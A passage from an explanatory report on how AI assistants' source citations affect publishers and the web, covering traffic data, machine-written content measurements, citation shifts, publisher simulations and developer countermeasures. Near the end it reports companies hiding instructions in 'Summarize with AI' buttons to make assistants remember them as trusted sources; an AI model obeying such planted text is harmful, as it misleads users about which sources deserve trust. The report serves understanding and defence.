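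It is less clear how much of this was caused by AI. Peyronnet cites an estimate by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan that Google's AI Overviews cut daily traffic to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Abu-Fadel cites a Pew Research Center study that found people clicked on a source in an AI Overview only about 1% of the time. But Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that AI is not the root cause, because direct visits and searches for publishers' names had been falling for some time. That is hard to reconcile with the growth in direct visits that Southern reports, although the two sources may cover different publishers and periods.

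None of these figures measures the extraction rate in Peyronnet's model. The extraction rate is the share of a page's total value that assistants keep, while a 40% fall in referrals is a change from one year to the next. The figures also don't show how much publishers have stopped writing. Flynn and Fischer link the loss of traffic to layoffs and mergers, which may reduce what newsrooms produce, but nobody can observe what laid-off reporters would have written.

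Publishers' expectations could matter as much as their current losses. In a Reuters Institute survey of 280 media leaders, respondents expected search referrals to fall by a further 43% within three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. A publisher who believes this may put up a paywall long before those readers leave.

### Who blocks AI crawlers?

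News publishers began blocking AI crawlers early. By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research reported by Abu-Fadel. A 2025 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, cited by Peyronnet, found that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restricted AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. Restrictions were also most common among high-quality media.

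This pattern fits the prediction that the best publishers leave first, but there are other explanations. Large sites have lawyers and technical staff, and a famous newspaper has a better chance of selling a licence. Many small site owners may never have opened their robots.txt file. A site that restricts AI crawlers may block only the training crawlers, in which case assistants can still cite it.

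Large publishers that block AI crawlers get less traffic than they would if they didn't, according to a study by Zhao and Berman that Peyronnet cites. Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA suggests protecting premium journalism and leaving freely available articles open as a compromise. In July 2026, Southern reported in *Search Growth Slows, Publishers Weigh Leaving Google* that some major publishers were thinking about leaving Google.

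Most of these departures may have little effect on assistants' answers. Peyronnet cites work by Fan and colleagues, who found that models trained without the pages of sites that had opted out kept their general knowledge, but did worse in specialised fields when major publishers were missing. Several sources usually report the same election result, while a trade journal may be the only one to have tested a particular valve. If the journal blocks crawlers, its readers can still find the test, but an assistant that respects the block has to rely on other writing about valves.

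## How could we tell whether the whole web is drifting?

Ecosystem drift is a change over time in the whole body of published pages. Ines knows how she changed her own kettle reviews, and a marketing firm can count the lists in which companies rank themselves first, but neither can tell from this how the web as a whole is changing. To measure drift, researchers have to choose which properties to track and which pages to include. It is harder to find out how much of a change is due to AI assistants, because many other things have changed the web in the same years.

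### What to measure, and on which pages

Assistants could affect at least six properties of the web, and every obvious way of measuring them has a weakness.

| Property | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Share of pages that open with the answer | Fashions in writing change anyway |
| Topics | Number of subjects covered, and pages on each | New products and events create new subjects |
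| Diversity | Similarity of pages that answer the same question | Pages can differ in wording but repeat the same facts |
| Evidence | Statistics, quotations and links per 1,000 words | Invented statistics count too |
| Quality | Ratings by experts who don't know a page's date | Experts can rate only a small sample |
| Open publishing | Number of pages that anyone can read | A site can stay online after its owner stops maintaining it |

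Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the AI company xAI produces with a language model, is an example of the last problem. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reported in August that xAI appeared not to have updated any article since 24 April. More than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review. A page count would still include all its articles. AI systems had cited them about 356,000 times, by one estimate.

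It would also help to track quality–ranking alignment, which Gao and colleagues measured only in a simulation.

The choice of pages matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose ten sites review kettles, and four publish tables of noise levels. Over the next year, one more site adds a table, two sites without tables close, and two new sites launch with tables. An assistant retrieves five sites whenever someone asks about kettles.

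| Sample | Sites with tables, start → end | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The eight sites that existed all year | 4 of 8 → 5 of 8 | Do publishers change their pages? |
| Every site a new crawl finds | 4 of 10 → 7 of 10 | Has the web changed? |
| The five sites the assistant retrieves | 3 of 5 → 5 of 5 | Has the assistant's reading changed? |

Only one publisher edited anything, yet the share of sites with tables rose from 40% to 70% in the full crawls. The share among retrieved sites could have risen even if nobody had edited, opened or closed a site, because a new version of the assistant might retrieve sites with tables more often. The year-long study of product reviews had the same limitation, since it followed search results.

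### How much of the web have language models written?

The best measurements of change across the web are of text written by language models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies a large part of the web. The pages came from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and the researchers ran them through programs that detect machine-written text. Because these programs make mistakes, the researchers estimated the rate of false alarms from the early crawls, when hardly any page could have contained machine-written text.

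By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, classified whole websites instead of single pages. They checked 15 pages per site and counted the sites whose prose was mostly machine-written, with little human input. Martinez also reports Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of AI search, in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated.

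| Sample | Machine-written share |
|---|---|
| All pages, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 24% of pages |
| Pages on the most-linked sites, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 11.6% of pages |
| Pages on the least-linked sites, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 27.5% of pages |
| Common Crawl, January to July 2026 (He and Govindan) | 20.9% of sites |
| Bing results for how-to questions, 2025 (He and Govindan) | 13.6% of sites |
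| Pages from an audit of AI search (Martinez) | 16% of pages |

The first three figures come from the same study, so the differences between them aren't due to the detectors or the date. The most-linked group includes WordPress.org, the European Union and the *Financial Times*, while the least-linked group includes a French roofing contractor and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Someone who followed only the famous sites would find less than half as much machine-written text as someone who followed the obscure ones. The gap between He and Govindan's two figures is harder to interpret, because the Bing results are older and come from a different sample. Both figures are also lower bounds, because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models.

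Visokay and colleagues cite research by the firm Graphite, which found that the machine-written share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026, while their own figure for all pages kept rising. Both findings can be right, because if 40% of new pages are machine-written every year, the share among all pages keeps rising towards 40% as new pages accumulate. That wouldn't by itself explain why the rise sped up, so it may also matter that Graphite looked only at articles in English.

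Visokay and colleagues also checked whether the growth came from a change in the mix of sites. The overall machine-written share rose 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026. Of this, 15.7 points came from rising shares within the two least-linked groups of sites, and only 1.4 points from those groups making up more of the web. But the researchers drew new samples of sites for each crawl, so we can't tell whether the owners of existing sites started using language models or new machine-written sites replaced old ones.

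These studies measure how people produce text, not whether they adapt it to assistants. Ines adapted to an assistant when she typed a noise table into her review by hand, but she added no machine-written text. The roofing contractor may have used a language model because writing is a chore, without thinking about citations. Studies of word use have the same limitation. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words such as "delves" that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release, but a scientist who asks ChatGPT to polish an abstract is probably trying to get it into a journal.

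The timing doesn't settle the question either. Machine-written text grew faster after January 2025, as AI search was spreading. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had reached more than 100 countries by early 2025. But better and cheaper writing tools could also have caused the faster growth.

### Comparing topics

One way to separate the effect of assistants from everything else is to compare topics where people use assistants a lot with topics where they rarely do. Suppose pages in both groups contain 2.0 statistics on average before assistants become popular. Three years later, the average is 3.0 in the first group and 2.6 in the second. If the first group would otherwise have changed as much as the second, 0.6 of its increase would have happened anyway, and the rest is a candidate for the effect of assistants:

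(3.0 − 2.0) − (2.6 − 2.0) = 0.4

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general fashion for data. The 0.4 is only a candidate because other causes may have affected the two groups differently.

The most obvious alternative explanation is AI writing. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the machine-written share rose by 10.8 percentage points a year among pages only in English and by 4.8 points among pages with no English. It is also much higher on .com sites (29.5%) than on .edu or .gov sites (about 6%). If the first group consists of product reviews on .com sites and the second of local history on university sites, language models could have added the extra statistics without any publisher thinking about citations. Researchers could match the pages by language, length and type of site. They could also leave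 out pages that look machine-written, but this would exclude pages from publishers who used a language model because they wanted to be cited.

The two groups may also have already been diverging. If the gap in statistics had widened by 0.3 over the three years before assistants became popular, and would have kept widening at that rate, only 0.1 would be left to explain. Martinez recommends checking earlier trends in this way, and repeating the calculation for dates when nothing happened, as the Glasp study did.

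Search engines are another possible cause. In January 2026, an unconfirmed change to Google's ranking reduced the visibility of dozens of major brands, mostly of their blogs and other informational pages. In *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?* (2026), the SEO consultant Lily Ray examined 11 of the affected sites and concluded that losing visibility on Google could mean losing AI citations too. If the sites' owners then rewrote their blogs, they might have been trying to regain Google rankings, AI citations or both.

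Even if assistants are causing the drift, publishers may not be adapting to them. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) warns that lost traffic could weaken publishers' incentive to maintain their sites. If hobbyists gave up while magazines with more statistics per page survived, the average number of statistics per page would rise even though nobody had added any. Following the same sites over time would reveal this, since the surviving sites would show no increase.

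These problems could make the 0.4 too high, but it could also be too low. A magazine that adds statistics to its kettle reviews may use the same template for its local history pages. The comparison group would then contain part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. No topic is completely free of assistants, and finding a clean comparison group will get harder as more people use them.

### When an assistant changes overnight

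A sudden change in which sources an assistant cites can serve as a natural experiment, an event that affects some people and not others, much as a researcher might have arranged. Publishers can't rewrite thousands of sites in two days, so a shift that fast must come from the assistant, its search system or a fault in the measurement. Researchers could then track whether the publishers that gained or lost citations publish differently in the following months.

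ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5.5 in May 2026 is a promising case for studying publishers. Sistrix collected 100,000 German-language answers a day and found that 47% of citations shifted between websites within 48 hours, compared with 1% to 2% on ordinary days. Citations of the newspaper *Die Welt* roughly doubled, while those of the job site Indeed fell by 47% and those of Tripadvisor by 53%. Sistrix points out that OpenAI may have changed the search system at the same time as the model, but this hardly matters here because publishers' incentives changed either way. A bigger problem is that newspapers and job sites differ in many other ways, so a fairer test would compare job sites that lost many citations with those that lost few.

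Even the largest falls in citations provide limited evidence. According to seoClarity, a company that sells search tracking, ChatGPT's citations dropped on 8 March 2026 and again on 19 April, when they fell by more than 80% in the United States, Britain and Germany. The fall affected nearly every publisher, leaving few unaffected ones for comparison. By May citations were returning to their earlier level, so many publishers may have heard about the fall only when it was nearly over. The data are also inconsistent. SeoClarity reports a fall of 86% to 94% in all five countries it tracked, but also says that Italy recovered in April. *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* (2026), by Promptwatch, another tracking company, dates the start of the decline to about 4 March.

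Crowe reported falls of up to 90% for major publishers. Their Google rankings held steady, so the falls probably didn't happen because their pages got worse. But 90% was the worst case, and chatbots send most publishers such a small share of their readers that even a newspaper with a fall that large might not change what it publishes. If researchers found no response among publishers, that would tell them little about how a kettle shop that depends on ChatGPT for sales would respond.

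Reddit's case shows how hard it can be to find out why a site's citations fell. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that the site's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August, according to Promptwatch. Some news outlets attributed the fall to a change on 8 August, when ChatGPT began to restrict many of its searches to particular websites. The share of such searches jumped from 0.37% to 16.8% in a day. But Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* notes that the sharpest fall came six days later, and that Promptwatch can't rule out a fault in its own data collection.

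Reddit's share of citations fell similarly in September 2025, from about 10% to about 2%. Around the same time, Google stopped letting automated tools request 100 search results at once. Klonick and DiResta describe a leading theory that this cut off one of the ways ChatGPT found Reddit threads, although the SEO firm Semrush doubted it could explain the whole fall. If the theory is right, a small technical decision at Google changed which websites another company's assistant cited.

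If the August fall was real, it could still help to show why companies post disguised advertisements. If the advertisements became rarer on Reddit after August but not on other forums, that would support the moderators' suspicion that companies write them for chatbots.

A change in what assistants cite is most informative when it involves a feature that publishers can easily add or remove. Seer Interactive tracked the same set of questions and found that ChatGPT's citations of list articles fell by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026. Researchers could check whether companies then published fewer lists in which they ranked themselves first. Companies might have kept publishing them because they hadn't noticed the drop or because the lists still did well on Google.

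### Why one answer isn't enough

Researchers can recognize an abrupt change only if they know how much an assistant's answers normally vary. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 questions from Switzerland to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Mode every day for about six weeks. They compared the sources from one day to the next using the Jaccard index:

similarity = sources in both answers ÷ sources in either answer

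If two answers cite six sources each and share three, they cite nine different sources in all, and their similarity is 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33. Schulte and colleagues found that the average similarity from one day to the next was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the subject. When they asked each question up to ten times in quick succession, the similarity was almost the same, at 0.32 to 0.43. Most of the apparent change from day to day was therefore randomness rather than change in the web or the assistants.

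Someone who checked twice, a month apart, could easily mistake this randomness for drift. If an assistant cites a site in 30% of its answers, an estimate from ten answers has a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, the margin is about 3 points. The answers need to cover many different questions, because the sites an assistant cites for quiet kettles are a poor guide to those it cites for toasters. Martinez advises varying the wording and the date as well, and adding runs until the margin is small enough for the purpose.

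Change over longer periods does seem to be real. Martinez cites an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which the pages Google's AI Overviews cited two months apart overlapped by only 18%, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. Part of that gap may be random, since AI Overviews also vary more from one run to the next.

Answers without citations need to stay in the data. In Schulte and colleagues' repeated runs, 42% of ChatGPT's answers included citations, so a site cited in 20% of those answers would be cited in about 8% of all answers. If ChatGPT searches less often, every site loses citations even if the way it chooses among sites hasn't changed. This seems to explain much of the fall in citations in March 2026, when the share of American answers with no citations rose from 28% to 48% in seoClarity's data.

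Looking only at cited pages can create patterns that don't exist on the web as a whole. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes the list of sources shown to users as a "collider", a statistical term for something with more than one cause. Suppose an assistant cites a kettle review if it comes from a famous site or has an unusually clear answer. Nearly all the cited reviews from obscure sites will have clear answers, because they wouldn't have been cited otherwise. A researcher might conclude that obscure sites write more clearly, when there may be no such difference among all kettle reviews.

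A study that counts only citations could miss a change in what the assistant recommends. *Ask Again* (2026) reports that answers based on the same sources, and even the same search query, can list different products.

Collecting so many answers by hand is impractical, but OpenAI's API could be used instead. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that the API matches the websites ChatGPT cites more often than the exact pages. The API may therefore be good enough for tracking whether ChatGPT moves from citing newspapers to citing shops, but not for tracking which kettle review it cites.

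### Accurate answers can hide a loss of diversity

The web can get worse without an assistant's answers getting worse, so the company that runs the assistant might not notice. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested one such case.

The researchers, who work at the South Korean search company Naver, took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten pages from Google for each. They then had GPT-5 nano, a small language model, act as an SEO specialist and write 20 new articles per question, each combining a random selection of the original pages. They added these articles to each question's pages one at a time until two-thirds of the pages were synthetic. At each stage, a search system picked the top ten pages, and a language model used them to write an answer with citations. The researchers tried two search systems, one that matched keywords and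 one that used a language model to rank the pages. In the table, the figure for keyword search comes first.

| Synthetic share of all pages | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 77% / 79% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 87% / 82% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

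By the end, more than four in five citations went to synthetic pages, but the answers were about as accurate as before. One reason is that the synthetic articles were more accurate than the original pages from Google. Another language model judged 67% of the synthetic articles correct, compared with 52% of the originals. An article that combines several sources can leave out an error that appears in only one of them.

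The new articles only rearranged what was in the ten original pages. That is a danger, even though a reader who wanted one correct fact would have lost nothing. Suppose Ines is the only reviewer who has measured how loud a certain kettle is, and 20 articles repeat her figure. An assistant could cite five pages that agree, and the figure would look well confirmed although it rests on a single measurement. If her sound meter was faulty, none of the other pages would reveal it. If Ines gave up her site, answers about existing kettles would stay accurate for a while, but nobody would test new kettles.

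Yu and colleagues measured diversity only indirectly. They counted every synthetic page as a loss, even though some may have combined facts in a useful way. They also treated Google's results as original, although some of those pages may have been machine-written too. A better measure would trace each fact to whoever first established it and count the independent origins. The experiment also can't show that the web is heading towards two-thirds synthetic pages, because the researchers chose that share.

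When the researchers added deliberately misleading pages with false names and numbers, the system that ranked with a language model kept almost all of them out of the top ten. With keyword search, they made up 19% of the top ten at the end. The model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them, but accuracy with keyword search still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. With 1,000 questions, a difference that small could partly be chance.

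### Has anyone isolated adaptation to assistants?

No published study appears to have separated publishers' adaptation to assistants from the other causes of change on the live web. The student contests isolated the effect of a ranking on writing, but they took place in a classroom. The Glasp study followed a real site, but it measured visits to pages that the site's owners had deliberately rewritten.

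The closest design compares two groups of Reddit communities. Google's AI Overviews can draw on most communities, but Google's policy excludes those with sexually explicit content, which still appear in its ordinary search results. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and compared the two groups before and after 15 August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries. Relative to the excluded communities, daily comments in the eligible ones rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

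The effect was more than twice as large in communities about opinions and personal experience as in those about facts, presumably because a summary can replace a factual post more easily than it can replace a discussion. This advantage largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page.

The comparison is imperfect because part of the "before" period came after AI Overviews became available to all American users in May 2024. Explicit communities may also follow different trends from the rest of Reddit. More importantly, Zhang, Cui and Zhang counted comments and commenters but didn't examine whether people wrote differently. They found no clear effect on the number of new posts. The extra comments could come from people who found a discussion through Google and joined in without thinking about being cited.

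*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) comes closer to studying what publishers do. It covers whether they block AI crawlers, what jobs they advertise and what formats they publish in, but treats these as responses to generative AI in general. About 75% of the top publishers had blocked such crawlers at some point since mid-2023, which is the opposite of trying to be cited. Publishers can also emphasize visual content because language models can't easily reproduce it. A study of drift that collected only text would miss that response.

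## Can developers foresee the pressure and weaken it?

Before releasing a new version of an assistant, its developer can test which kinds of page it tends to use as sources, and so predict much of what publishers will start adding to their pages. Outsiders are less able to run this test. OpenAI's API only partly reproduces the citations that ChatGPT's users see, as Southern reported, and Google prohibits automated queries to its search engine without express permission, even if they only check rankings. No AI company appears to have published results from such a test.

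### Testing an assistant before release

The engineers need a set of ordinary pages and a list of features to vary. *Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) describes pages by thirteen features that would make a good first list, including an opening summary, headings, length, statistics, quotations, technical terms and an authoritative tone. For each feature, the engineers make a second version of a page that changes only that feature. They put one version at a time into the assistant's index and ask the same questions repeatedly. The difference between the two versions' citation rates measures the assistant's preference for that feature.

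Small preferences are hard to detect because answers vary a lot. If the assistant cites the original page in 30% of answers and the edited one in 35%, the engineers need about 1,400 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company that runs the assistant can easily produce that many.

The engineers then estimate what each feature would cost to fake. The figures in this example are invented.

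| Addition to a kettle review | Gain in citation rate | Cost to someone who tested the kettle | Cost to someone who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 4 points | A few seconds | A few seconds |
| Table of noise levels | 5 points | Half an hour | Ten minutes, with the manufacturer's figures |
| Video of the kettle boiling beside a sound meter | 5 points | Half an hour | A kettle, a meter and an afternoon |

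All three additions help about equally, but the date and the table would soon spread to reviews by people who had never used the kettle. The engineers could try to remove the assistant's preferences for the date and the table, or at least watch for this change after release.

Developers who test one edit at a time may wrongly conclude that publishers gain nothing by rewriting, because some combinations of features can make a page more visible even when single edits don't. Liu and Xu tried the nine edits from the first GEO experiment, with GPT-4o mini writing the answers. An unedited page had 13.3% of the visibility, and each edit lowered its share to between 10.9% and 12.2%. Liu and Xu then searched for good combinations of features. Their system starts with the features of pages the assistant often cites and has a language model write a new page for each combination. It keeps the pages that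 no other page beats on both visibility and quality, varies their features at random and tests again. After eight rounds with eight combinations each, the resulting pages were consistently more visible than the unedited ones.

Thirteen features can form 8,192 combinations even if each is only present or absent, so a search like this is more practical than testing every combination. But a language model also wrote the unedited pages in this experiment, and a search that starts from human writing might produce different results.

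### Simulated publishers

An audit shows what the assistant rewards on today's web, but to see what happens once publishers respond, a developer can have language models play the publishers. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that copies the design of the student contests, with four or five language models competing for each query under a hidden ranking rule. (The publishers in Gao and colleagues' CHASE simulation had an easier task because they received the winners' features as targets.) A typical competition had 30 queries and 30 rounds, and the researchers produced 22 datasets with different models, instructions and ranking rules.

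The simulated publishers copied winners, as students do, but their texts became more alike than the students' texts. One person often dominated the students' contests, where the best player won 2.6 times as many rounds as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times among the language models. All the players in a competition used the same model and differed only in an assigned character, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. This may explain why their texts were more alike and their wins more evenly spread.

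The choice of model used to simulate the publishers affected the competition more than the ranking rule did. When Google's Gemma 2 simulated all five publishers, only about half the texts in a ranking still differed from one another by the end, while Meta's Llama 3.1 copied less. A developer who used the simulator to compare two ranking rules could therefore mistake an effect of the model for an effect of the rules. Repeating the comparison with several models would help avoid this mistake.

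Telling the players not to copy preserved more variety, but the top-ranked texts were slightly lower in quality and relevance in most rounds. Copying a winner can spread useful content, so a fall in variety isn't always harmful.

Real publishers will also use software that has learned to compete. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained such agents in three steps:

1. Copies of a language model compete for several hundred queries over 30 rounds each.
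2. The researchers pair the highest-ranked text from each round with the lowest-ranked one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write texts like the first and less likely to write texts like the second.

They tested the agents in the same simulator, now called LEMSS. Each player would win 20% of rounds by chance. Against untrained agents built on other models, the best trained agent won 60% and its strongest opponent won 11%. Against untrained copies of its own model, it won 75% and the best of them won 10%. An agent that had practised only on rankings of its own drafts, without competitors, won 29% against the other models. A forecast that ignores rivalry may therefore underestimate what publishers can achieve. The benefit of training also depended on the model, since a trained agent built on Llama did no better than its best opponent.

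A simulation can overestimate how much publishers gain by editing their pages. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) found that a language model's edits raised pages' rank less when a different language model did the ranking. If a developer uses its own model both to simulate publishers and to rank their pages, the simulated publishers may have an advantage that real ones lack.

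The worst gap is that simulated publishers can only rewrite texts of about 150 words. In February 2026, Microsoft described companies that had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026), the instructions were meant to make the assistant of anyone who clicked remember the company as a trusted source. A simulated publisher that can only edit a short text cannot invent that button or buy an old Reddit account. A developer could find more of these tricks by paying SEO specialists to compete on a test version of the assistant, although the specialists would have a reason to keep their best ideas for their clients.

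### Rewarding features that are costly to fake

A feature can separate honest publishers from imitators if honest publishers can produce it with less effort. Economists call such a feature a costly signal. Suppose publishing a video of the noise test takes Ines 2 units of effort, because she has already done the test, and would take an imitator 8.

| Reward for the video | Ines's gain | Imitator's gain | Who publishes one? |
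|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −7 | Nobody |
| 5 | 3 | −3 | Only Ines |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | Both |

The video shows who has tested the kettle only if the reward stays between 2 and 8. A reward of 5 works, but a reward of 10 is too high, even though the assistant's opinion of videos may be sensible.

A reward that is below the imitator's cost may not stay below it for long. If twice as many people use the assistant next year, a citation may be worth twice as much, and a reward of 5 becomes 10 without any change to the assistant. If video-generating software cuts the imitator's cost from 8 to 3, even a reward of 5 is too high. The developer would have to repeat the cost estimates regularly.

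A high cost doesn't help if honest publishers have to pay it too. If the reward is 5, a certificate that costs everyone 8 would keep out both Ines and the imitator.

A site's reputation takes years to build, so it seems to be a good signal that is hard to fake. *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* (Ray, 2026) suggests that ChatGPT uses reputation this way, limiting some of its searches to already trusted sites in order to avoid spam. This is an outside consultant's interpretation of the search queries, but it would explain the sudden rise in such searches in August 2026.

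Imitators can take advantage of another site's reputation by publishing there. Google's spam policies give the example of a school's or university's website that hosts an outside company's reviews of payday loans. The researchers who invented a concept and got four AI search tools to cite it also relied on other sites' reputations. Southern reported that they posted about it on sites that such tools already cite.

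This measure hurts honest newcomers. If ChatGPT looks for kettle reviews on only five famous sites, it can't cite Ines, however carefully she tests kettles.

### Ranking for variety

If a search system marks down pages that repeat what a higher-ranked page covers, publishers should have less reason to copy the top page. Students in the 2025 contest run by Mordo, Reinman and colleagues did copy less when the ranking rewarded variety. In 2026, Reinman and colleagues studied whether this kind of ranking also leads to a stable outcome, in which no publisher wants to change its page, and found that it depends on how the system rewards variety.

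xQuAD, a common method for making search results more varied, favours pages that cover interests the higher-ranked pages have neglected. Suppose half the people searching for kettles care about noise and half about price. A page about noise alone scores 1 for one group and 0 for the other, an average of 0.5. In the researchers' model, a page halfway between the two subjects scores 0.75 for both groups, so the first publisher writes that. Because this page serves both groups equally well, xQuAD discounts both interests equally, and the halfway page is also the second publisher's best choice. Every publisher ends up publishing the same page.

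Another method, xMMR, rewards a page for differing from the pages ranked above it. A copy of a higher-ranked page earns nothing, so identical pages can't be a stable outcome. But with three or more publishers, there may be no stable outcome, and the publishers may keep rewriting their pages.

Reinman and colleagues propose a fix in which the system fills each position with the page that adds the most value for the reader, given the pages above it. They assume that each publisher earns the value its page adds. If the first publisher then writes the most valuable page, the second writes the page that adds the most to it, and so on, no publisher can gain by changing its own page.

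| Ranking method | Stable outcome guaranteed? | Different pages? |
|---|---|---|
| xQuAD, interests evenly balanced | Yes | No, all identical |
| xQuAD, interests unbalanced, three or more publishers | No | – |
| xMMR, two publishers | Yes | Yes |
| xMMR, three or more publishers | No | Yes, if there is one |
| Repaired xQuAD, interests evenly balanced | Yes | No, all identical |
| Repaired xQuAD, two unbalanced interests | Yes | Yes |
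| Repaired xMMR | Yes | Yes |

The repaired xMMR is the only method here that guarantees both stability and variety in every case, but the proof makes the strong assumptions that publishers know the ranking method, compete for one query and earn exactly what their page adds for readers. A kettle shop, for example, earns money from sales, which may have little to do with what its page adds for readers. Nobody has tested the repaired methods with human publishers.

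Favoring variety can also hurt readers directly. If nine careful reviewers agree that a kettle leaks, a system that favors pages that differ from the rest will move up a tenth page that denies it. The system needs to distinguish a neglected subject from a false claim, and a publisher who knows how it ranks pages can easily supply the false claim.

### Adding chance to the choice

When an assistant always picks the best-scoring page, a tiny improvement can be worth a lot. Suppose Ines's review scores 0.78 for usefulness and her rival's scores 0.80. The citation is worth $200 a year, and the rival gets all of it. If a $50 edit would raise Ines's score to 0.81, she gains $150 by making it. Now suppose the assistant chooses at random instead, giving the better page a 55% chance and the other 45%. The same edit raises Ines's chance by ten percentage points, which is worth only $20, so she leaves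 her review alone.

Readers lose little in this case, because 45% of answers use a page that is only 0.02 less useful, an average loss of 0.009. If the second page scored only 0.40, the average loss would be 0.18, twenty times as much. A developer could limit the lottery to pages with nearly equal scores, but then the publisher of a page just outside the group would have a strong reason to get it in. Making each page's chance of selection rise gradually with its score avoids that cutoff.

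The support for this measure is mostly theoretical. Ben Basat and colleagues proved in 2017 that ranking by relevance can be suboptimal, and they also found cases in which some randomness serves users better. Reinman and colleagues describe a related proposal by Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz for recommendation systems. It uses the Shapley value, the method of dividing credit that Peyronnet suggests for payments, and guarantees stability and a form of fairness among the people who supply content.

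Assistants' choice of sources already varies by accident. In an analysis reported by Search Engine Land, 11.6% of ChatGPT prompts switched to a different main search source when someone repeated them. The overlap between the pages in the two runs was roughly half as large when the source switched as when it stayed the same. This variation doesn't remove the incentive to edit. If an edit raises a page's average citation rate from 30% to 50%, the publisher still gets more citations over thousands of answers, however unpredictable each one is. Choosing sources by lottery weakens the incentive only if it brings the average citation rates of edited and unedited pages closer together.

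Choosing sources at random also makes answers less accurate for people who may depend on them. Someone who asks for the safe dose of a medicine needs the best source every time. Random choice is easier to justify for questions about kettles, where several pages may be about equally good.

### Changing the rule often

An edit brings in extra money only while the assistant favors it. In the earlier example, a noise table cost Ines $100 and brought in an extra $150 a year, or $12.50 a month, so she needed eight months to recover her costs. If the assistant stops favoring tables after six months, she loses $25 and may be more cautious next time. But if a language model can make the table for $10, she recovers that in less than a month. When rewriting is cheap, a developer who relies on this measure has to make changes to the assistant much more often.

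The trained agents give some idea of how much changing the ranking rule would help. The agent that won 60% of rounds under the rule it had trained on won only 27% to 29% under three unfamiliar ones. It still won more rounds than its best opponent each time, though in one case the difference could have been chance. A second agent, trained on another rule, won 44% to 58% under unfamiliar rules. Some of what an agent learns therefore carries over, presumably because all these rules reward relevance in some form.

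Google changes its spam detection several times a year without telling publishers beforehand what it will catch. Its March, June and August 2026 updates each rolled out in less than three days (Search Engine Journal, 2026), too little time for most publishers to adapt. Bevendorff and colleagues found that spam sites often vanished after an update and that affiliate pages then slowly returned, so frequent updates may limit the problem without solving it.

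Sudden changes hurt honest publishers too. A newspaper can't plan its staffing around unannounced falls in ChatGPT citations like those Crowe reported. More basically, the assistant always has to look for relevant and accurate pages, so the developer can rotate only the assistant's preferences for superficial features. If the developer knows a feature is superficial, it would do better to stop rewarding that feature altogether.

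### Secrecy and disclosure

Developers can keep their rules secret, as OpenAI mostly does, so that spammers don't know what to fake. Secrecy slows adaptation but doesn't prevent it. The trained agents learned to win from the order of the texts alone, without access to the ranking rule or any scores.

Secrecy also favours publishers who can afford to test. A large retailer can pay for the 2,800 answers it takes to compare two versions of a page, while Ines can ask a dozen questions in an evening. Google's ban on automated rank checking adds to the imbalance because it restrains only the publishers who obey it. Publishers who can't test may copy whatever they see at the top, as the students did when Goren and colleagues planted irrelevant pages there.

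Microsoft has chosen to disclose more. Its *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* describes a report, available since February 2026, that shows site owners which of their pages Microsoft's AI answers cite and how this changes over time. Google offers a similar report. Both reports are free and give small publishers some of the data that large ones buy from visibility trackers. But they also make it easy for site owners to find out which tricks work, by editing a page and watching the report afterwards.

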